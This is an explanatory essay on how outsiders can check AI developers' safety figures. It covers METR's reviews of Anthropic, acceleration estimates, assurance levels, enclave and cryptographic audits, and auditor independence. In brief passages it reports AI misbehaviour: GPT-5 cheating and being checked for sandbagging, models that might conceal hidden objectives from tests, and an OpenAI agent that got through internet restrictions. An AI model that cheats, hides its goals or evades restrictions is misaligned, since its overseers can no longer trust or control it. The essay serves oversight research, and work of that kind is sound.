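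METR rated the follow-up messages as a minor problem, and the summaries it received gave it no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But following up in only one direction can bias a result even without pressure. Suppose four of the 16 people misread the question, two answering too high and two too low. If the company contacts only those with high answers, it corrects only the first two mistakes. The result then looks more reassuring than the staff's real opinion, even though every correction was right. The same bias arises when a developer has people reread only the replies that an AI grader flagged as harmful.

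Despite these criticisms, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but for other reasons. These included METR's own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original report. A reader who knew only that METR agreed would wrongly conclude that the survey had passed the check.

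### An acceleration of "less than a factor of 2"

The next case involves a roughly correct number and a literally true sentence. Anthropic has set itself an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company reaches it when it makes two years' worth of progress in one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about METR's work ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring what happens inside its own AI development.

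In the public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate the speedup implied by one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and got a factor of 1.97.

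The public statement "less than two" passes an arithmetic check, since the estimate was 1.97. But that is only 1.5% below the threshold, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of this kind. If 1.97 could be wrong by just 10% in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 2.2. The indicator therefore couldn't establish which side of the threshold Anthropic was on, yet the public wording placed it firmly below. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

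Anthropic had a partial defence, because its best estimate was below the threshold and it thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. It had probably not crossed the threshold yet. But an early-warning threshold exists so that people can prepare before they are sure, so readers most need to know that the company might already have crossed it. A small difference matters more near a threshold, as it does for a borrower close to breaching the terms of a loan.

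In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" by then. It also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", a passage the Associated Press quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR added that Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely it could describe the acceleration.

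METR again accepted Anthropic's conclusion about catastrophic risk but objected to how the company had reached or described it. This time the counts were correct, but the public version left out the uncertainty, and only someone who had read both versions could have noticed. According to Rodriguez, shortly after METR published, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share offering that it had crossed the line, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models.

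### METR's own estimate

METR also made its own estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied internal data and interviewed about 15 key staff from 12 August to 29 October. The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models by date and compared how steeply they rose before and after October 2025. The later rise was 1.9 times as steep (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which is roughly two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

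This interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but leaves out some other important sources of error, such as the choice of models. The index also has no natural unit, so whether a ten-point gain at the top of the scale represents as much progress as one lower down depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is spread. Brinsa reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well. Other changes mattered less. Rodriguez notes that nearly every estimate stayed near two when METR varied its statistical methods, swapped benchmarks and left out certain models.

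The figure depended partly on which models were in the data. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An outsider who repeated the calculation perfectly with public models would have got a lower number and been unable to tell why.

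The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different objection, which Rodriguez calls the strongest she has seen. Anthropic trained its Mythos model at a much larger scale than its earlier models, and a larger training run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Over a short period, that jump can look like a lasting increase in the pace of progress. For example, if the index used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 19, but 5 of those 19 points came from the jump, the underlying pace was 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one. Ord's reading of Anthropic's real scores also gives about 1.4.

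METR's reply depends partly on evidence that readers can't see. Scores kept rising quickly after Mythos in the newest unreleased models, which made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris pointed out that the test scores were the main part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic hadn't redacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. Economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to test a related doubt with public data, expecting to undermine METR's result, but came away convinced by it.

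The various estimates are easier to compare side by side.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|
| Capability index, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Uncertainty in each model's score |
| Same index, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 | Choice of assumption |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | No range quoted by Infobae |
| Ord's reading of the scores | About 1.4 | Single alternative reading |
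| METR's judgement from all its evidence | About 2 (1.3 to 3) | Values that wouldn't surprise METR |

METR reached the figure in the last row by judgement. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, and METR wrote that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's wording in full but also summarises the range as "CI ~1.3x-3x", as if it were a confidence interval. No formula produced those limits, and nobody can recompute them. METR also hadn't seen significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding had changed several times and it wasn't confident. The news story that KSL carried put this more strongly, reporting that researchers "found there were no 'bottlenecks'".

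METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Its estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration was much more subjective. On a simple reading, other causes would account for about 0.2 of the 0.9 increase over Anthropic's old pace, so without AI's help Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times that pace. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

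Staff gave far higher estimates of their own productivity, reporting in informal emoji polls on Slack that they were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Someone who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still wait weeks for a training run, and ten quick experiments may all fail. So a company could easily be improving its models only twice as fast even if everyone there feels 12 times as productive.

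METR also gave reasons the true figure could be lower. The index measures tasks that are easy to grade, so it may exaggerate progress in open-ended work. Anthropic may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make its later pace look better. Its acceleration looks smaller when compared with other companies' models rather than its own past. METR's possible explanations are that Anthropic was catching up or that it had tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals had.

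METR relied on Anthropic's records and staff. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it didn't re-measure the scores that went into its 1.9. If Anthropic had graded its newest models more generously than its old ones, METR might have noticed from the sample tasks and answers it received, but recalculating the trend wouldn't have revealed it. METR's work is a strong check on what Anthropic inferred from its scores, but a weaker check on the scores themselves.

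### What Anthropic removed

Readers can check even less than METR could. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. The agreement allowed METR to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR did this in a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

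Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a fuller explanation in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

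Anthropic's safety argument for the redactions is reasonable. If faster AI progress is dangerous, a detailed account of what makes it faster is dangerous too, much like a full account of a jailbreak. But the same details would help Anthropic's competitors, and the company was about to sell shares to the public, so an outsider can't tell which redactions it would have made for safety alone. METR recorded Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them.

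The redacted evidence may not have been decisive. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it. Someone who read all 100 pages might still disagree about the factor of two, but at present only people who work for METR or Anthropic can read them in full.

There are good reasons to believe that METR reported its view honestly, though the view could still be wrong. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access to models and free use of them. It has also published criticisms of Anthropic.

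### Cases from one unusually open developer

Some of METR's findings about Anthropic were favorable. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger that Opus 4.6 might secretly work against its users or developer, METR judged that Anthropic had "generally clearly represented" the evidence, though more analysis would have helped in places. Even in the review of the staff survey, METR found Anthropic's published summaries generally consistent with what the company had told it privately.

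Some reviews are more thorough than others, so a lack of reported problems doesn't always mean the same thing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined another part of the August report and published their review without redactions. But they called it relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. This approach could not have caught a missing survey answer like the one METR learned of only through correspondence. Anthropic has since given six METR employees access broadly similar to that of its own risk staff.

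A careful developer with a strong interest in safety miscounted a survey of only 16 people, and later published a sentence that hid how close the developer was to its own threshold. These cases show that such errors happen, but not how common they are. METR didn't pick the figures it checked at random, and a handful of reviews of one company is far too few to estimate a rate for the industry.

Published criticisms make a poor basis for comparing companies. METR could find the miscount only because Anthropic ran the survey, published its result and answered METR's questions about it. A developer that keeps such surveys private, or never runs them, will have no public mistakes of this kind. If customers or regulators count published criticisms against a developer, they will give other developers a reason not to run or publish such surveys.

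Comparable checks at other developers are rarer. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR tested the model and asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist" about matters METR couldn't see. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. An AI review of the model's written reasoning also suggested that GPT-5 wasn't deliberately underperforming, and caught many cases of the model cheating. This was a useful check on METR's own results, but METR had to take OpenAI's answers largely on trust.

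An outside test of another OpenAI model, o3, produced a much larger gap, although it measured mathematics rather than safety. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. The released model solved about 10% when the research group Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. The two tests used different versions of the problem set, and OpenAI had changed the model before releasing it. Epoch AI also suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software. Both figures could therefore be correct, but anyone who relied on the December announcement would have expected the released model to solve more than twice as many problems as it did.

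## Can an outsider confirm a figure without taking the developer's word?

METR recalculated the trend in Anthropic's capability scores but had to accept the scores themselves. With more access, it could have repeated some of the tests that produced them. How much a reader still has to take on trust depends largely on which checks an outsider was able to carry out.

### Five checks, from weakest to strongest

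The table applies to any test score, such as the 3% reported by the developer whose model answered 12 of 400 harmful requests.

| Check | Errors it catches | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the documentation | Missing details, contradictions, conclusions that don't follow | The report, preferably the private version |
| Recomputing the score from logs | Wrong arithmetic, dropped items, bad grading | All the replies and the grading rule |
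| Re-running a sample of the tests | Altered logs, a lucky or selected run | The tested model version, the requests and the settings |
| Matching the tested model to the deployed one | A figure that describes a different product | Both versions |
| Running independent tests | A test of the wrong thing, weak elicitation, a model tuned to the developer's test | Broad access to the model, with time and expertise |

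Reading a developer's documents takes little effort and can reveal serious faults. METR relied mostly on document review when it found Anthropic's February argument about automated research inadequate. But a reader can't tell from a summary of replies whether the replies were invented.

An outsider who has the logs can count the flagged replies and grade them again. Suppose the developer's grader missed six harmful replies, making the true count 18. Rereading the 12 flagged replies wouldn't reveal the error. A random sample of 60 of the other 388 replies would have a 64% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 95% chance would require a sample of about 150. For a test this small, the outsider may as well read every reply. But even complete and correct logs would give a misleading figure if the developer ran the test three times and handed over only the best run.

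A rerun can catch this, but it is only a rough check. If each request has an independent 3% chance of success, a second run of 400 requests could produce 3 to 21 successes by chance. In a smaller rerun of 100 requests, 0 to 6 successes would be consistent with the reported 3%. If the true rate were 6%, twice the reported figure, the developer would still pass that check about 61% of the time.

Comparing the two runs reply by reply is much more sensitive, if the outsider can reproduce the replies. This requires the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the full text the model received, and the seed that fixed its random choices. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of a closed model never have these. An auditor working on the developer's premises could have them.

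The tested weights may also behave differently in the product. Brundage and colleagues list system prompts, filters, tools, memory and request routing between models among the settings that can change behaviour, and they warn that an audit can go out of date within days. An auditor can send the same prompts to the tested and deployed versions and compare the patterns in the replies, which should reveal a complete replacement of the model. This method probably won't catch a provider that sends a small share of its traffic to a cheaper model. Song notes that such substitutions are undetectable from the visible text at low rates.

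Independent tests are the only check on this list that can show that the developer's own test was poor. Evaluators need more access than a customer has to run them. For example, they need a version of the model without its safeguards to find an upper limit on what it could do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, and that the EU's Code of Practice asks for "appropriate" access without defining it.

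However, an independent test doesn't confirm the developer's figure. If an evaluator writes 400 new requests and the model answers 28 of them, the evaluator's 7% and the developer's 3% could both be correct. A new test is the right check on the safeguard, but anyone who doubts the developer's honesty should rerun the original test.

### The AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much an audit leaves untested. They give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

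| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Queries to several model versions, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Some view of the model's internals; sample logs; decision records; staff interviews | Full access to all models; any process, decision or relevant employee | Tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice; several independent teams |
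| Sample conclusion | Three weeks of testing gave no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests, and the company followed its release rule | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Hardware and cryptographic records confirm that the company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts at evasion |
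| Blind spots | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | Systems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Collusion; compromised monitoring or hardware | Evasion methods and cryptographic flaws that nobody knows about |
| Cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
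| Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | Already achievable | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the two highest levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. A level describes how confident the auditor is in its conclusions, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible.

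At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. AAL-2 is the lowest level that would do much to confirm the developer's 3%, because it is the first at which auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests and verify that the model they examined is the one in use. Even at AAL-2, auditors assume that nobody is actively deceiving them, and audits at both levels are better at finding mistakes than fraud.

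The higher levels also cover more of the company. A developer usually has many models, including internal ones with fewer restrictions, so an audit can be right about the flagship product and still miss a riskier system. At AAL-3, auditors look for undisclosed models by comparing the company's total use of computing power with its declared activities. Somewhat like a matching entry in a company's books, this gives them a second record to check against, but only for large uses of computing power. Two extra runs of a 400-request test would use far too little to be noticed.

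AAL-4 uses methods from arms control. Brundage and colleagues think countries such as the United States and China might one day need it to verify an agreement on AI safety. Auditors would destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering, and would offer rewards to whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing power.

### What auditors have managed since January

In the pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR looked for risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use themselves. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The assessment lasted four weeks, which fits AAL-1 better than AAL-2.

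METR's later assessment of Anthropic's pace of research was closer to AAL-2. METR had eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff, but it couldn't rerun the company's tests, and the ability to rerun tests is the part of AAL-2 that matters most for checking a score.

Six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors by 31 December, and those auditors could produce more audits of this kind. The accord doesn't set an assurance level, so a three-week review and a year-long one could both satisfy it.

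### Running a test inside secure hardware

An auditor who reruns a test usually has to show the developer the questions or gain access to the developer's model, and either side may refuse. Secure hardware can avoid this problem. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed area of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read or change what runs inside. The chip can also sign a statement of exactly which software the enclave has loaded, using a key that nobody can extract.

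*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit designed around these features. The auditor and the developer first check the chip's signature to confirm that the enclave is running the agreed program. The auditor then sends in the test and the developer sends in the model, both encrypted so that only the enclave can open them. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result, along with a signed statement that ties the result to hashes of the model and the test. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The statement goes into a public log. Customers can later use the model in another enclave, which runs it only if its hash matches that of the audited model.

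Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a small Llama model. The prototype worked but was slow, producing 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. (The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but that compares the GPU with a conventional processor running without an enclave.) Running the model in the enclave cost roughly twice as much as running it on the same type of processor without one.

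These overheads are tolerable for a small test. At the prototype's rates, 400 replies of 500 tokens each would take about 30 hours and cost $12, compared with 17 minutes and 24 cents on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

The limits on the model's size were more serious. The researchers had to compress the model to fit it into memory, and its score on a knowledge test fell from 58.9% to 51.4%. A developer can prove that it made the compressed copy from its real model, but that doesn't prove the two behave alike. The GPUs with enclaves available in 2025 could hold larger models, but the largest models need several GPUs, and an enclave couldn't span more than one.

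Everyone involved also has to trust the maker of the secure hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Running the same audit on hardware from several vendors makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely, since one broken enclave is enough to expose the model or the questions.

In August 2026 Google took double-blind evaluation from a prototype to a commercial model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests in which Google couldn't see the evaluators' prompts and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, is one of Google's smaller ones and ran in an enclave with GPUs. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied the software, as it explains in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. In January, Brundage and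 colleagues had noted that Anthropic and the UK's AISI had tried the same software only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

Two evaluators took part. AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, used unpublished prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), only AVERI decrypted and graded the replies in its run. Anyone who relies on that score therefore has to trust AVERI's grading instead of Google's.

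### Proving a computation without secure hardware

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the hardware maker. The developer publishes a commitment, which binds it to a specific set of model weights without revealing them. The developer then supplies a proof with each reply. Anyone can use the proof to check that the committed model produced the reply, without seeing the weights or rerunning the model.

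Full proofs of this kind take much longer to make than to check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an existing system took 388 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 7 billion parameters, and 2.4 seconds to verify it. At one such proof per reply, proving the developer's 400 replies would take about 43 hours. Song cites a more efficient system, but its proofs still take 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read a prompt. Both figures are for models or set-ups far smaller than a leading developer's whole service.

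These systems also prove a slightly different computation from the one that ran. They use a version of the model that works in whole numbers, while real models use decimals with rounding. Song points out that the two computations can diverge over a long reply, and then even an honest developer can't produce a valid proof.

Lighter methods check less of the computation or make different assumptions. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes one that commits to a whole run in 5.8 milliseconds, but its proofs are nearly 20 times as large, and its security does not depend on cryptographic assumptions alone. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) report that their method adds about 1% to the provider's computing time on a Llama 2 model.

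Song's own system, published in November 2026, checks random samples of the computation as it actually ran. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, k samples catch the problem with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. With σ at one half and 105 samples, the chance of missing the problem is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. The chance has to be that small because a dishonest provider could generate many proofs and submit one that happens to pass. Even after 2⁶⁴ tries, the provider would have about a 1 in 2 trillion chance of success.

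At those default settings, though, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong in every reply, or replace just under half of the words, and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch providers that save money by swapping in a cheaper model, and they seem sensible for that. They are too loose for a safety test, because a few words can separate a refusal from a harmful answer. Lowering the allowed share of errors to 10% takes 6.6 times as many samples and roughly 6.6 times the computation. One proof already took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Checking a proof of that size takes only about a hundredth of a second.

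Even a perfect proof would show only that a particular model produced particular replies and that a particular grader flagged 12 of them. Some of those 12 could be false alarms. If the 400 requests are nothing like real attacks, the proof certifies an irrelevant test. A developer that knows the questions can also practise on them in private, then certify only the run it likes.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

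The person who chooses the test and writes the conclusion may still have reasons to please the developer. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required heavily polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions but let each factory choose and pay its auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Working with the state's pollution regulator, they ran a two-year randomized trial with 473 factories. The control group kept the old system. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent engineers to repeat the measurements at a random sample of the audited factories, a step called a back-check. In the second year, auditors earned more if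 their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had complied, and their more accurate reports led the factories they audited to pollute less.

The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each of random assignment, central payment and back-checks contributed to the improvement. A company's AI evaluator may also care more about its reputation than a local pollution auditor does. But the basic incentive is the same whenever a company can replace an auditor who reports bad results.

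Back-checks might work even better for AI than for factories. A chimney's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can store the exact model version so that a second evaluator can rerun part of the test months later. Randomly assigning evaluators would be harder, because few organisations have the expertise to test a frontier model and the developer has to give each of them access to confidential information.

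None of this is standard practice yet. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which experts consider a threat to evaluators' independence, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor, but only at AAL-3 and above. For lower levels, they propose rules such as disclosing the terms of each engagement and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies.

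### METR's terms at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced the closest arrangement so far between a leading developer and an outside evaluator. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

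METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a removal as long as it doesn't reveal the information. These terms followed hard bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish.

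Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive less information than METR but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A favourable report from the lowest tier deserves less weight, since readers can't know whether Anthropic would have allowed an unfavourable one.

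The right to dispute redactions is valuable, but it doesn't give readers the evidence. Readers of the heavily redacted report on Anthropic's acceleration still had to rely on METR's judgement.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of procedure. Krell expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and so leave some things unreviewed.

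Krell is right that six people can't check everything, but they can check a sample, as auditors do. Suppose a risk report contains 200 figures, of which 10 are wrong. Six people could check 30 at random, which would give them an 81% chance of finding at least one error and let them estimate how common errors are in the rest. The choice has to be random, because a team that checks whatever it has time for, or whatever the company's staff mention, learns little about the remaining figures. Even a random sample that small can't rule out a single serious problem that someone has hidden.

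The comparison with banks also fails because bank examiners have legal powers and banks can't choose them, whereas Anthropic chose METR, which has no legal power over it. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, so the arrangement addresses the payment problem, but it lacks the Gujarat trial's random assignment and back-checks. A second evaluator with similar access and the freedom to repeat some of METR's work would provide the back-checks.

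### Claims that something is absent

Some claims may be impossible to confirm with any of these checks. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that behavioural tests can't establish that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals its objective whenever it is tested leaves the same record as a model with no hidden objective, so better prompts, more scenarios and honest logs don't help.

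A safety claim is called "fragile" if an independent party can't check it reproducibly under comparable conditions, or if the evidence isn't structured in a way that supports the claim. A fragile claim can still be true. "The model has no hidden objectives" is fragile for the second reason, even if anyone can repeat the tests behind it.

The argument is sound for a model that conceals perfectly, but a real model might slip. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that such a model would reveal it in 1% of test scenarios. After 300 independent scenarios without an incident, the reviewer's estimate should fall to about 0.5%. If such a model would never slip, the estimate should stay at 10%, even after 3 million scenarios. Clean tests are therefore evidence against a hidden objective only to the extent that the reviewer has reason to expect slips.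 That reason can't come from the tests themselves, and it weakens as models get better at recognising tests.

Seth and Sankarapu also claim that governments now demand proof of such absences, but this part of their case is weaker. They reviewed 21 laws, policies and similar documents, but checked only four against the original text. They also judged what evidence each document would need, which is different from what it legally requires. California's SB 53, which they rate among the hardest to verify, requires companies to summarize their own risk assessments truthfully, but not to prove that a hidden objective is absent. The greater danger is that readers take those summaries as proof.

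Examining a model's internal activity could help. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes of this activity caught 95–99% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even at that accuracy, if only 1 reply in 1,000 were deceptive, about nine out of ten flags would be false alarms. Researchers also need examples of deception to build a probe, so a probe that flags nothing may only rule out deception that resembles those examples.

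Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods are immature and could produce fragile claims of their own, so they propose a voluntary pilot that requires three kinds of evidence to agree. A probe would have to predict the behaviour. Researchers would then disable the parts of the model that seem responsible and see whether the behaviour changes. They would also compare the model before and after safety training to confirm that the training produced the mechanism. An independent verifier would repeat all this in an enclave, on a fixed computing budget, and publish the results, including any failures. Seth and Sankarapu think parts of this are feasible for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters but not yet for the largest ones. If the pilot fails, they want governments to ask developers for narrower claims.

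Tests of behaviour can often verify narrower claims, as Seth and Sankarapu concede. Their examples are limits on a specific capability, demographic bias, and robustness to specified attacks. Showing that a model has an ability is easier still, since one successful demonstration is enough. An outsider can confirm that a model didn't sabotage safety research in 300 described scenarios, though testing can't show that it never would. An outsider can also test whether the company's monitoring catches sabotage staged by researchers, which is useful to know whatever the model's objectives are.

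## When is an estimate good enough for a manager's decision?

Outside checks take weeks or months, and managers often have to decide sooner. They may use a test result to decide what engineers change in next week's training run, whether to deploy a new filter, or whether to keep a launch date. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. A monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and the company paused training on its most capable models, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*.

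The time available for checking before a launch has also shrunk. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that periods of internal use have since shortened, and that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

An estimate can be good enough to justify a company's own precautions, yet it may be too weak to persuade others to act. In explaining a change to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. Those tests therefore can't show whether the risk is low or high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models existed by the time the trial finished. The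 company applied its stricter safeguards anyway, but admitted that the same uncertainty gave it a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act.

### Acting below the threshold

Suppose a developer plans to tighten security around its model weights once AI has made its research twice as fast, a speedup of 2.0. Its best estimate of the current speedup is 1.6, with a standard error of 0.3. If the company tightens security needlessly, it loses $1 million of work. If the speedup has already passed 2.0 and the company does nothing, its expected loss is $20 million, because thieves could take a more dangerous model. (All these numbers are invented.)

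The manager should tighten security even though the best estimate of the speedup, 1.6, is below the threshold of 2.0. The gap is only 1.33 standard errors, so if the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 9% chance that the true speedup is above 2.0. Doing nothing then has an expected cost of 0.09 × $20 million, or $1.8 million, while tightening security has an expected cost of 0.91 × $1 million, or about $0.9 million.

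More generally, if C is the loss from needless action and M is the loss from a missed crossing, the manager should act when the chance of a crossing exceeds C/(C + M). Here that is 1/21, or about 5%. With a standard error of 0.3, the chance reaches this level when the best estimate is 1.5, so the company should act at that estimate or above. This is 0.5 below the threshold, a safety margin of the kind the EU's Code of Practice requires, though the Code doesn't specify a size.

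The answer depends on both the error and the costs.

| Standard error | Chance that the speedup exceeds 2.0 | Best estimate at which to act, if costs are 1 and 20 | Act on an estimate of 1.6 if a missed crossing costs at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | 1.67 | 43 times as much as needless action |
| 0.3 | 9% | 1.50 | 10 times as much |
| 0.5 | 21% | 1.17 | 4 times as much |

In this example, a vague estimate is a reason to act earlier, because a wider margin of error means a greater chance that the true value is over the threshold. Managers often treat vagueness as a reason to wait.

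The last column makes the decision easier. With a standard error of 0.3, the manager only has to judge whether a missed crossing would cost more than ten times as much as needless action. The manager can judge this even though nobody knows whether a missed crossing would cost exactly $20 million.

The 9% is only as reliable as the standard error used to calculate it, which usually accounts for random variation but not for problems such as weak elicitation. If the staff think they have underestimated the speedup by about 0.1, the best estimate becomes 1.7 and the chance of crossing the threshold rises to 16%. The calculation also assumes the manager has no other evidence about the speedup.

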